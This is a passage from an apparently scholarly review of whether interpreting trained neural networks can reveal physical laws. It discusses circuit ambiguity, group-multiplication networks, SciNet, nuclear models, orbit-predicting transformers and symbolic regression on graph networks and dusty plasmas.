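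*Retrieval is Enough* tests how well simple lookup can interpret activations, in order to judge how much trained interpreters depend on their training data. Its agent receives an activation but not the text that produced it. The agent searches 26 million stored activations, each paired with its surrounding text, for the closest matches and guesses their common theme. It then subtracts that theme from the activation and searches again. The agent identified the main concepts in a passage better than a trained interpreter or a sparse autoencoder did.

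The trained interpreter did best on another task, identifying a secret word that a model hints at but never states. It guessed the word or a closely related one 80% of the time, compared with 73% for the agent and 51% for the autoencoder. Matching an interpreter's performance by lookup doesn't prove that the interpreter works by lookup. *Retrieval is Enough* describes its results as a lower bound on what retrieval can do.

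This possibility is a problem for discovery because a lookup method can only return what somebody has already written. The agent did badly on summaries of bills in Congress until the researchers added legal documents to its database. If an activation represented a relationship that nobody has described, a lookup method would return the nearest familiar one, much as the frost rule names the wrong but correlated input. A fair test of whether interpreters can do better would need answers that are absent from their training text.

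### Many explanations for one network

Several incompatible explanations of one network can pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is on and that they are not both on, or by checking separately for "first on, second off" and "second on, first off" and combining the results.

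The network is small enough to search exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues first found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right answer for every input when run alone. They then interpreted each unit in a circuit as a logical step such as "and" or "or", and kept every interpretation that was consistent with the activations. Each circuit had an average of 536 such interpretations, for about 45,500 explanations in all.

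They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of units that might carry out the steps. This time they tested each match by giving a group of units the activations it would have had for a different input and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 matches that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm. Intervening on activations is a stricter test than observing them, but it still did not distinguish between the two algorithms here.

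As Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number. These are toy networks, and large ones may behave differently, but the last few layers of a bigger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s contained 3,209 valid circuits.

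All 45,500 explanations describe the same relationship between inputs and output, so they don't cast doubt on a claim such as "canker follows a late frost on heavy soil". But they differ in the intermediate steps they attribute to the network, which casts the most doubt on the most ambitious claim, that a network relies on a hidden quantity nobody has named before.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that one could accept explanations that predict and control the network, even if they aren't unique. They point out that classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. This position is reasonable for an engineer, but a scientist who announces a new quantity based on a network's success needs evidence that the network uses that quantity rather than an alternative.

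### Three accounts of one algorithm

Between February 2023 and October 2024, three teams of researchers studied the same kind of small network and gave three different accounts of its algorithm. The network has one hidden layer and learns to combine permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. There are 120 permutations, and doing any two in sequence has the same effect as a single one of the 120. The network receives two permutations and has to identify that single one. Mathematicians call the 120 permutations, combined in this way, a group. Its multiplication table has 14,400 entries, and the network learns all of them, including those that were not in its training data.

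Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained this with a branch of mathematics that assigns each rearrangement a matrix, a square grid of numbers. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. With ρ(a) for the matrix of a rearrangement a, their account of the network has three steps:

1. Look up ρ(a) and ρ(b) for the two inputs a and b.
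2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab), the matrix of the combined rearrangement.
3. Score each possible answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c. The trace is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal.

If c is the right answer, undoing it cancels ab exactly and leaves the matrix for "change nothing", which has the largest possible trace. The right answer therefore gets the highest score.

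Chughtai and colleagues had good evidence for the algorithm. Traces from two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores. When they removed the part of the activations that corresponded to ρ(ab) for the more important set, the loss, a measure of error, rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, compared with about 4.8 for random guessing. When they replaced the relevant activations with exact matrix entries, the loss fell by 70%. They reported the same algorithm in networks trained on seven different groups.

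Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up for permutations of five and six objects and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. They noticed instead that each input's contribution to a given hidden unit took only a few distinct values. By their account, a typical unit helps to detect whether the combined rearrangement takes an object from one particular place to another.

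In one example, the first rearrangement moves the object to a middle place, numbered 1 to 5, and contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 accordingly. The second contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, according to the middle place from which it would move an object to the destination. The contributions add up to zero exactly when the two middle places are the same, which means that the object reaches the destination. Knowing whether this happens for each of the 25 pairs of starting place and destination is enough to identify any rearrangement. A coset, in this example, is the set of all rearrangements that move an object from a given starting place to a given destination.

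Much of the earlier evidence fits this account too. Stander and colleagues proved that a network that counts shared cosets would also produce output scores that correlate with the traces, so they used the hidden units to distinguish the two accounts. Each unit passes on positive totals and turns negative ones into zero, so a total of −2 looks the same as a match. If the units' function is to detect zero, the network should improve when they use absolute values instead, which turn −2 into 2 and so keep it distinct from a match. Across 128 networks, this change reduced the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The matrix account gives no reason to expect such an improvement.

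*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) concluded that each account was partly right. The network does contain the matrices, but they act on a small, fixed set of vectors, or arrows, and each matrix only moves these arrows onto one another. The most important set of matrices acts on five arrows, evenly spaced in four dimensions. Because there are so few arrows, a unit can take only a few values, as Stander and colleagues had observed.

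Each hidden unit corresponds to a pair of arrows, p and q. With v for another fixed arrow, the network's score for a possible answer c is approximately a sum of terms of this form:

score(c) = −Σ [p · ρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)q] × max(0, v · (p − q))

The part in square brackets is the overlap between p and q after the matrix has moved q. If c is the right answer, the matrix moves nothing, so the overlap is greatest when p and q are the same arrow. In that case p − q is zero and the term disappears. If c is a wrong answer, the matrix shifts large overlaps onto other pairs, where they lower c's score.

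Wu and colleagues tested this account by using it to derive a guarantee of the network's accuracy. They wrote a program that takes the real weights, builds the idealised network that the explanation describes, and calculates how much the real outputs could differ from the ideal ones. Where the right answer leads by more than that margin, the program can certify that the real network gets it right. If the explanation is bad, the guarantee is weak but still true. For permutations of five objects, the program was three times as fast as checking every pair, and it certified an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. The earlier accounts alone yielded no useful guarantee. For the other 55% of networks, either the explanation is incomplete or the calculation overestimates the possible difference.

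All three groups had big advantages over anyone who studies a network trained on scientific data. They knew the right answer to every question, could test every input and had well-developed mathematics for describing what they found. The first account had also held up under the interventions used to test it. Its algorithm is a clear and provably correct way of combining permutations, and Chughtai and colleagues knew of no earlier description of it, yet the account still seems to have misdescribed the networks it came from. Barez and colleagues report recent calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. An attempt to reproduce the findings, followed by a prediction that could have failed, revealed the problem here.

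### What each check can rule out

No single check rules out every error.

| Check | What it can rule out | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the extraction on an untrained network | A result that comes from the inputs or the method rather than from training | The result may depend on training and still describe the wrong relationship |
| Test on inputs where rival rules disagree | Any rule that gives the wrong output on those inputs | Rivals that nobody has thought of, or that always give the same outputs |
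| Change the activations and observe the output | A quantity that the activations encode but the network does not use | Rival accounts may predict the same changes |
| Derive a guarantee from the explanation | An explanation that omits something the network needs in order to be accurate | Another explanation may support an equally good guarantee |
| Build the network so that it can be read as a formula | Any difference between the formula and the network | The network may be inaccurate, or the formula too long to understand |

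Comparing the network with an untrained one takes little effort and works with almost any extraction method, so there is little reason to omit it. Testing rival rules takes more thought because someone must first propose a rival. For the frost rule, a list of the inputs that correlate strongly with frost would supply one. Interventions are most informative when two accounts predict different results, as with the switch to absolute values.

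Guarantees are the most rigorous check but the hardest to transfer to a new field. Wu and colleagues' program certifies accuracy, so it requires the right answer for each input, which someone looking for an unknown relationship doesn't have. The networks were also small enough to test on every input anyway.

Designing a network as a formula avoids a separate approximation. In *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, Leandro (2026) trains networks whose weights end up as −1, 0 or 1 and whose units limit their outputs to between 0 and 1. Łukasiewicz logic allows statements to be partly true and defines "x and y" as max(0, x + y − 1), "x or y" as min(1, x + y), and "not x" as 1 − x. A unit that adds two inputs and subtracts 1 therefore computes "and" exactly, and a unit that only adds them computes "or". If every unit fits such a pattern, the formula computes exactly what the network does, so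 its fidelity is 100%.

Leandro's three training methods sacrifice accuracy. On heart-disease records, they averaged between 57% and 61%, far below the 84.5% that Craven and Shavlik's ordinary networks averaged on a heart-disease dataset of the same size. Leandro also presents a five-factor formula from a single run that scored 85%, but this is hard to reconcile with a results table in which all ten runs of the same method scored 60.0%. The five factors are established predictors of heart disease, and Leandro says the result is not a clinical discovery.

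Leandro reports that only one formula from the six datasets needed no approximation. It came from a benchmark whose designers wrote the rule that sorts imaginary robots into two classes. The formula is "not (body shape or jacket colour)", where each term stands for one particular shape or colour. It classified 97.2% of the 432 test robots correctly, but the average over ten runs was only 71.4%.

Leandro attributes the remaining 2.8% to errors that the benchmark's designers added to the labels. A likelier explanation is that the designers' rule has a second part, which also admits robots with a green jacket and a sword. The formula misses 12 of the 432 robots, or 2.8%, because they qualify only under this second part. If so, the formula describes the network perfectly, but the network has not learned part of the designers' rule.

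## Whether an accurate network contains the law behind its data

Leandro's robot classifier was accurate but had not learned the designers' whole rule. Extraction can find only what a network contains, so the discovery claim depends on whether an accurate network also contains the law behind its data. Some networks trained on physics seem to contain such laws, or large parts of them, but others apparently don't, even though they predict almost perfectly.

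### Planets seen from the Sun

Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, designed a network called SciNet to be easy to read. Its first half compresses the observations into a few numbers in a middle layer. Its second half answers a question, such as where a pendulum will be in two seconds, using only those numbers. Krenn, in *Physics Insights from Neural Networks*, notes that the middle layer always had fewer than ten units, which made the network easier to study.

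In the best-known test, Iten and colleagues gave SciNet the directions of Mars and the Sun as seen from Earth and trained it to predict those directions for the following weeks. The data were 3,665 simulated weekly observations from Copernicus's lifetime. With two units in the middle layer, the typical error was below 0.4% of a full circle. The two units stored combinations of two angles that were not in its data, the positions of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun.

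These angles are useful because they change steadily. From Earth, Mars usually drifts one way against the stars but sometimes turns back for a few weeks. From the Sun, Earth advances by about 6.9° a week and Mars by about 3.7°. Iten and colleagues allowed SciNet to update its two numbers, r, only by adding a fixed amount, b, each week:

r(next week) = r(this week) + b

The simulated planets moved in circles at constant speed, so their angles follow this rule exactly when seen from the Sun but not when seen from Earth.

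SciNet's designers did not program it to put the Sun at the centre, but their simplified solar system and update rule made this the natural solution. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) repeats the result with a different network and notes that the original depended on the hidden quantities changing uniformly over time. Mars actually speeds up as it nears the Sun, so no fixed weekly step would fit its angle exactly.

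SciNet needed less help with other problems. For a pendulum that gradually slows down, it used one of its three available units for the damping and another for the spring constant, which sets the frequency. The third stayed almost unchanged. For two colliding particles, its single middle unit stored their total angular momentum, which the collision conserves. Iten and colleagues report that SciNet worked on every example they tried.

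The quantum test by Iten and colleagues comes closest to a real discovery because it doesn't require a guess about what the units mean. They trained networks with different numbers of middle units to predict measurements on qubits, the simplest quantum systems. The error dropped until there were two units for one qubit and six for a pair, the numbers quantum theory gives. But the error for one qubit also fell slightly with a third unit. They attribute this to a technical limitation, because the states of a qubit form a sphere, and describing a sphere with two numbers requires a jump, like the one in longitude from 360° back to 0°. An analyst who didn't know quantum theory might have concluded that a qubit needs three numbers.

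### Nuclei on a helix

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, trained more conventional networks on data about 3,363 atomic nuclei. Given the number of protons, Z, and neutrons, N, a network had to predict properties such as the binding energy, the energy needed to pull the nucleus apart. Since 1935 physicists have had an approximate formula for this, which treats the nucleus as a drop of liquid. With A = N + Z, it is:

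E = a₁A − a₂A^(2/3) − a₃(Z² − Z)/A^(1/3) − a₄(N − Z)²/A + δ

The binding energy grows with the volume of the drop (a₁). The formula subtracts energy for particles at the surface, which have fewer neighbours (a₂), for the repulsion between protons (a₃), and for unequal numbers of protons and neutrons (a₄). The last term, δ, is positive when Z and N are both even and negative when both are odd.

The network represents each possible value of Z and of N as a long list of numbers. Kitouni and colleagues found the three directions in which these lists varied most. Plotted along these directions, successive values of Z or N formed a helix. When they lengthened the helix and ran the network again, the predicted energies shifted much as they would with a larger volume term. Widening the helix made the energy fall off more sharply on either side of the most stable nuclei, which resembles the effect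 of the term for unequal numbers of protons and neutrons.

They found further matches near the network's output. One component of the activations resembled the volume term, and another resembled δ. A third had a staircase pattern. The liquid drop formula lacks this pattern, but a later theory, the shell model, predicts it. In that theory, nuclei with certain "magic" numbers of protons or neutrons are especially stable.

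Kitouni and colleagues also tried to go beyond the known formula. Symbolic regression on two components gave a formula with a typical error of about 4,600 keV, compared with 8,000 keV for the liquid drop formula. The binding energy of an iron nucleus is about 490,000 keV. Formulas fitted directly to the data did considerably worse with the same number of adjustable constants, so the network helped the search. The new formula includes sin(0.25 − 0.13N + 0.2Z) and 0.97ᴺ, but they give no physical meaning for either expression and concede that the formula is less interpretable than the old one.

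### What a rediscovery shows

These cases show that a network trained only to predict can contain quantities that physicists consider fundamental, and that researchers can find them there. They are weaker evidence that the same methods would reveal an unknown law, because these were rediscoveries and knowing the answer helped the researchers.

Existing knowledge of physics helped researchers design SciNet and interpret the nuclear networks. Kitouni and colleagues scored how closely each component varied with each entry on a list of known physical terms, and presented the components that matched. A component representing a term that physicists had missed would match nothing on the list, so this comparison could not distinguish it from noise.

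Iten and colleagues acknowledge that people still find it difficult to gain insight from a truly new representation. Krenn hoped that physicists would apply SciNet to the rotation of galaxies, where stars move faster than the visible mass can explain. The network's representation might include hidden mass, a different law of gravity or something else entirely. Physicists could recognise the first two because they have already proposed them, but the third, which would be the most valuable, would also be the hardest to understand.

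### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses in the early 1600s, which was enough to predict them. Newton later explained the ellipses with his law of gravitation, which also applies to much else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn that law.

They used a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with 109 million weights. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets, to predict each position from the earlier ones. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (an R² above 0.9999). Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets don't move.

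To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues studied how it generalises from a few examples of a new task. In Newton's theory, everything about an orbit follows from its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If two planets are in nearly the same state, any simple function of the state has nearly the same value for both. A network that works from the state and learns the value for one planet should therefore give a similar value for the other. Their test, the inductive bias probe, has five steps:

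1. Invent a quantity by taking a random weighted sum of the numbers in the state, and calculate it for 100 points on simulated orbits.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on those points, which means training it a little further, so that it predicts the invented quantity from the orbit.
3. Repeat this with other invented quantities until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
4. Run all the copies on new orbits and measure how close their predictions are for each pair of inputs.
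5. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state instead of the orbit, and compare the results.

Write m(x) for a copy's prediction on input x. The closeness of two inputs x and y is then:

closeness(x, y) = −average over the 100 copies of (m(x) − m(y))²

The highest possible score is zero, which means that every copy gives both inputs the same value. If the network generalised from the state, its scores would follow the oracle's, but they did so poorly. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

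Vafa and colleagues then replaced the invented quantities with gravitational force. They gave the network the true force at 1% of the points for the eight planets of our solar system and had it predict the rest. Its predictions were poor, while an oracle given the true state did well. Next they fine-tuned the network to predict the magnitude of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems and tested it on 1,000 others. They ran symbolic regression five times, each on a different sample of 1,000 predictions, to search for a formula linking the predictions to the two masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r.

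| Source | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

From the oracle's predictions, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

The formulas for samples 2, 3 and 5 leave out distance. Their outer cosine always lies between 0.54 and 1, so the strongest force they can give is less than twice the weakest. The simulated planets had average distances from 0.3 to 42 times Earth's distance from the Sun, and under Newton's law that range alone changes the force by a factor of nearly 20,000.

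Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but the evidence supports a slightly weaker conclusion. The samples were drawn at random from one test set, so no physical difference separates them. When a search returns five unrelated formulas for such samples, probably none of them fits well. The network's predictions seem to follow no simple law, which is an equally serious problem for extracting one.

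The network may have had little chance to learn the planets' masses, which could explain part of its failure but not all of it. A planet is so much lighter than its sun that its mass barely affects its path, and the oracle received the masses directly. But in the test on our own solar system, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces so that the largest in each sequence was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, which visibly move each other. The probe gave nearly identical results, and symbolic regression returned a force proportional to m₁/eʳ.

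Vafa and colleagues' experiments with the board game Othello suggest that networks instead learn enough about the board to predict the next move. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always chose a legal next move. When the researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one.

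The Othello results also show that the probe can underrate a network, so a poor score does not prove that the network has learned nothing about the state. A transformer trained on Othello games scored no better on the probe's measures than an untrained one. But after both were fine-tuned to predict which colour had more pieces, the trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%.

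### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits to the network's design and made three changes.

Liu and colleagues first examined how the network represents space. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random code, so to the untrained network, neighbouring bins were as unrelated as distant ones. After training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, and the codes for points on a circular orbit formed four fuzzy clouds. Without a good map of space, a network can't calculate the distance on which gravity depends. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map might be stored in a form that a linear probe misses, but they avoided the problem by supplying the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

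This caused small errors in one prediction to carry over into the next and grow until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle imperfect inputs.

Even then, the activations of a network given 100 past positions mainly encoded Kepler's geometry and did not represent forces precisely. So the third change was to limit the network to the two most recent positions.

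| Past positions the network can see | R² for the size and shape of the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

Newton's law explains why two positions are the right number. Force determines acceleration, and two successive positions show how fast the planet is moving and in which direction. For a short time step Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

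A network given only two positions has to compute the last term, which depends on the force, but one given 100 can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Fitting the ellipse also gives better predictions, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise in any one of them.

The reply shows that transformers can represent forces, but not that they acquire Newton's law in full. Liu and colleagues simulated one planet at a time around a fixed sun whose pull at any given distance was always the same. The force therefore depended only on the planet's position, and the network had no masses to learn about. Two successive positions were also enough to determine the whole ellipse, so both networks had the information needed to compute both the force and the ellipse. The linear probes show which of the two is easier to read from the activations, but not whether the network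 uses what it encodes.

### Looking for an unknown law

Many physical laws besides gravity treat space as continuous and make the next moment depend only on the present one, so a researcher in a new field could reasonably try the same three changes, but would have difficulty knowing when they had worked. Without Newton's law to look for, Liu and colleagues would have had one network that took 100 positions as input and a less accurate one that took two. Anyone choosing by accuracy would have kept the first and found ellipses, which would have been a great discovery in 1600 but would not have led to the force.

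Nothing in the training data favored Newton's laws. In both groups' main simulations, planets don't pull on one another, so every orbit is an exact ellipse and Kepler's geometry is enough to predict it. Moons, comets and planets that disturb each other's orbits would make ellipses less useful, although a network might still learn another shortcut. It helps to check whether a task can be done without a law before looking for that law in a network.

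Both groups acknowledge that their tests require a target chosen in advance. The inductive bias probe needs a list of the quantities that make up the state, and a linear probe needs a quantity to predict. Someone looking for an unknown law may not know which quantities to choose.

Some checks don't need a target. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested networks that control a simulated device with the help of an internal model of how it moves. Let z be the network's encoding of the current situation, z′ its encoding of the situation after an action a, and f the internal model. A faithful internal model satisfies:

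f(z, a) = z′

The network's prediction of the next encoding should match the encoding of what actually follows the action. Checking this requires no knowledge of the physical law. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tried three leading designs on simple tasks, such as swinging up a pole attached to a cart, and found that none solved them by modelling the dynamics faithfully. One design did well on two tasks with images as input, although its internal predictions were almost useless. When they removed its other trained parts and planned with the internal model alone, performance dropped sharply. If an internal model fails this check, researchers have reason not to look for a law in that part of the network, though passing would not reveal one.

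Another approach is to compare networks with each other. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. The better a model predicted the energy of materials, the more its representations resembled those of the best model, as we would expect if the models were converging on something real. However, they might also agree because they learned from similar data, and Edamadaka and colleagues found that training data influenced the representations more than model design did. On structures very different from the training data, nearly all the models converged on representations that contained little information, so models can also agree because they are missing the same things.

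### The model and the world

Posner and colleagues base their distinction between interpreting a model and interpreting the world on such failures. They think the main obstacle is that networks often don't contain the real mechanisms, rather than that they are hard to read. Besides the orbit experiments, they cite single-cell models whose internal patterns reflected which genes are active together rather than which genes control others. They also note that equation discovery has mainly recovered known laws, although researchers have reported some formulas that were new to physics.

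They conclude that researchers can't simply extract explanatory structure after training and must encourage it during training. They propose networks made of reusable parts, each describing how certain variables affect others, with a preference for few, simple parts. No existing system fully does this, and they allow that larger predictive models might develop some of the same properties without being designed this way.

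SciNet supports their argument, because the angles seen from the Sun emerged under a restriction its designers imposed. So does the work of Liu and colleagues, whose network represented forces precisely only after they limited the information it received. But Kitouni and colleagues found several terms of the liquid drop formula in their nuclear networks after training, though they had not built any of them in. The claim that structure can't be extracted after training is therefore too strong as a general rule.

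The nuclear results also suggest when extraction is more likely to work. All the networks fitted their training data closely, but those that predicted unseen nuclei better tended to arrange the numbers in order and to separate even from odd more clearly. Training on several properties at once also improved the predictions of each. Accuracy on new cases, across several tasks, seems a better sign of useful structure than a close fit to the training data, although the orbit network shows that a network can predict new cases very well and still lack such structure.

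Posner and colleagues' distinction between the model and the world matters even here. The separation of even and odd numbers corresponds to a real property of nuclei, since protons and neutrons tend to form pairs. The helix, however, was a side effect of training, not evidence that nuclei have a helical structure. When Kitouni and colleagues trained networks without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the numbers still formed a continuous curve but no helix, and accuracy was roughly comparable.

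Retraining with different settings can expose such side effects, but ruling out a quirk of the data still requires new measurements. These may be hardest to get where the network would be most useful. For example, Kitouni and colleagues hope to extract corrections to the shell model for exotic nuclei, which matter for understanding neutron stars. They say laboratories cannot make these nuclei.

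## Equations extracted from networks in physics

Symbolic regression on the nuclear networks gave a formula that fitted well but had no clear physical meaning. The method has done better where researchers designed a network so that one part must compute something physical, such as the force between two bodies. They can then fit a formula to that part alone.

### Forces in the messages of a graph network

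Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, used graph networks, which treat a system as a set of bodies connected in pairs. Their graph network for moving particles contains two smaller networks. The first takes the masses, charges and positions of two particles and outputs a list of numbers, called the "message" from one to the other. The second takes the sum of all the messages a particle receives, along with the particle's own properties, and outputs its acceleration.

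This design resembles Newtonian mechanics, in which the forces on a body add up and the total determines its acceleration. But Cranmer and colleagues trained the network only to predict accelerations, so nothing explicitly required the messages to be forces. Their extraction has four steps:

1. Train the network on simulated particles while keeping the messages short. One way is to allow only as many numbers as space has dimensions. Another is to penalise large numbers, so that most of them shrink to almost nothing.
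2. Take the number in the message that varies most, and record it for 5,000 pairs of particles along with their masses, charges and separation.
3. Use symbolic regression to fit a short formula to these records. The search program evolves formulas much as Kodavanti and colleagues evolved rule sets, and favours those that are both simple and accurate. Do the same for the second network.
4. Replace both networks with their formulas, which gives one equation for the whole system, and readjust its constants to fit the original data.

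The network helps by dividing the search. If an equation has two parts and each has a billion candidates, there are 10¹⁸ combinations. Once a network has learned the two parts separately, the search program can look for each one alone, which leaves only two billion candidates. Cranmer and colleagues also ran the search program directly on simulations of six particles, and it returned a meaningless equation that fitted poorly. However, the graph network had a built-in assumption that accelerations are sums over pairs, and the search program didn't, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the network and how much from that assumption.

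The extracted messages need careful reading, as one of their tests shows. The particles moved in a plane, and springs with a natural length of 1 connected them. Write Δx and Δy for the horizontal and vertical distances to another particle and r for the straight-line distance. Apart from a constant factor, the spring's force has these components:

Fx = (1 − 1/r)Δx

Fy = (1 − 1/r)Δy

The formula extracted for the message was, after rounding:

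message ≈ (1 − 1/r)(0.60Δx + 1.36Δy) = 0.60Fx + 1.36Fy

Suppose the other particle is 3 units across and 4 units up, so r is 5. The total force is 4, with components of 2.4 and 3.2. The message is 0.60 × 2.4 + 1.36 × 3.2, or about 5.8, which equals neither the total force nor either component.

Cranmer and colleagues explain why the messages are mixtures. Let φ be the function that the second network uses to turn a total message into an acceleration, and let e₁ and e₂ be the messages from two neighbours. The accelerations that the two neighbours cause add up, so a network that is right for any number of neighbours must satisfy:

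φ(e₁ + e₂) = φ(e₁) + φ(e₂)

So φ can only rescale and mix the numbers in the message. If the message has as many numbers as the force has components, the mixing can be reversed, so the message must itself be a mixture of the force components. Almost any mixture works equally well, because the second network can undo it.

An analyst can therefore trust only part of the formula. The factor (1 − 1/r) appears in every possible mixture, so it describes the spring itself. The numbers 0.60 and 1.36 arose by chance in training, and someone who took them literally would conclude that springs pull more than twice as hard vertically as horizontally. Physicists know to ignore these numbers because space has no preferred direction. In a field without such a principle, an analyst could train several networks and keep only what their formulas have in common.

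Keeping the messages short was essential. Cranmer and colleagues compared four designs on eight simulated systems, one for each pairing of four kinds of force with two or three dimensions. Here R² measures how well a mixture of the true force components accounts for the main numbers in the messages.

| Design of the messages | R² with the true forces | Force laws recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 numbers, no restriction | 0.000–0.036 | 0 of 8 |
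| As many numbers as dimensions | 0.947–1.000 | 8 of 8 |
| 100 numbers, penalty on large ones | 0.977–1.000, but 0.002–0.004 for charged particles | 6 of 8 |
| 100 numbers, penalty on the information they carry | 0.185–0.883 | 4 of 8 |

Good predictions did not guarantee readable messages. For charged particles in three dimensions, the network penalized for large numbers in its messages predicted accelerations slightly better than the network limited to exactly three numbers per message. But its main messages, where the force law was expected to appear, were almost unrelated to the forces. The transformer that predicted orbits was also accurate without having learned Newton's law.

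### A new formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues then tried a problem with no known answer. They took 215,854 halos, which are clumps of dark matter, from a simulation of the universe and trained a graph network to predict each halo's overdensity, δ. This is how far the density of matter there exceeds the average. The inputs were the masses, positions and velocities of the halo and its neighbours.

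Only one of the 100 numbers in the messages varied noticeably, which made the search for a formula easier. The result was:

δ = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M)

e = Σ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rⱼ)^C₇)

M is the halo's own mass, Mⱼ and rⱼ are the mass and distance of each neighbour, and the Cs are fitted constants. The extracted formula had an average error of 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a hand-designed formula that adds up the mass within about 60 million light-years. A second extracted formula used speeds instead of masses and had an error of 0.120. This second formula could be useful because astronomers can observe halos' motions more directly than their masses.

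Cranmer and colleagues say the first formula makes physical sense because nearer halos should matter more. But the fitted value of C₇ is about 20, which makes the effect of distance almost all or nothing. A neighbour 10% closer than a cut-off distance counts for about 89% of its full weight, while one 10% beyond it counts for about 13%. The new formula therefore roughly adds up the mass within a fixed distance, as the handmade one does. Its advantage probably comes from where the cut-off falls and how the formula uses the halo's own mass. The overdensity was also averaged over a region around each halo, so the cut-off may partly reflect that averaging.

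The formula reproduces a well-known relationship between a halo's mass and its surroundings. Cranmer and colleagues found its other differences from the handmade formula "less clear" and left them for a later astrophysics study. So they had found a formula that was new to cosmology and more accurate than the handmade one before they could fully explain it. But the data came from a simulation that already included the law of gravity, so the formula summarises some consequences of that law.

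### Forces in dusty plasma

Stronger evidence of a new relationship comes from a laboratory experiment in *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* (Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS in 2025). A dusty plasma is an ionised gas containing small charged particles. Yu and colleagues levitated 9 to 18 plastic spheres, each about a hundredth of a millimetre across, in a chamber of argon and tracked them in three dimensions 200 times a second.

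They built Newton's second law into the model, along with three kinds of horizontal force:

accelerationᵢ = Σ (push or pull from each other particle j) + (force from the surroundings) − γᵢ × velocityᵢ

The last term is the drag from the gas. A separate neural network computed each term. The network for forces between particles received the two particles' horizontal distance, their heights, and a stand-in for their sizes, while the drag network received only the stand-in for size. Yu and colleagues also assumed that the horizontal force between two particles acts along the line joining them. They let the networks learn how that force depends on distance, height and size, and didn't require the two particles to affect each other equally.

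On data withheld from training, the model had an R² above 0.99 in all five experiments. This shows only that the model predicts the total acceleration accurately, since errors in two of the forces could cancel out. Yu and colleagues therefore estimated each particle's mass in two ways. They first used the drag to calculate the particle's diameter, and from that its mass. They then made a second estimate from the forces between particles, since two particles at the same height should push each other equally, so the heavier one accelerates less. The two estimates agreed closely, although the second relied on the manufacturer's figures for its overall scale.

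The networks' results confirmed an effect that physicists had predicted. Ions stream downward past each particle and form a positively charged wake beneath it. The wake attracts lower particles, so the forces between an upper and a lower particle are unequal. At the shortest distance in one example, one particle's acceleration was twice the other's, although the two had nearly the same mass.

Two further results conflict with common assumptions. To get them, Yu and colleagues did not search for a new formula. They fitted a standard one to the outputs of the network for forces between particles:

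force = (A/ρ)(1/ρ + 1/λ)e^(−ρ/λ)

Here ρ is the distance between two particles at the same height, and A is proportional to the product of their charges. The screening length, λ, describes how quickly the plasma weakens the force with distance.

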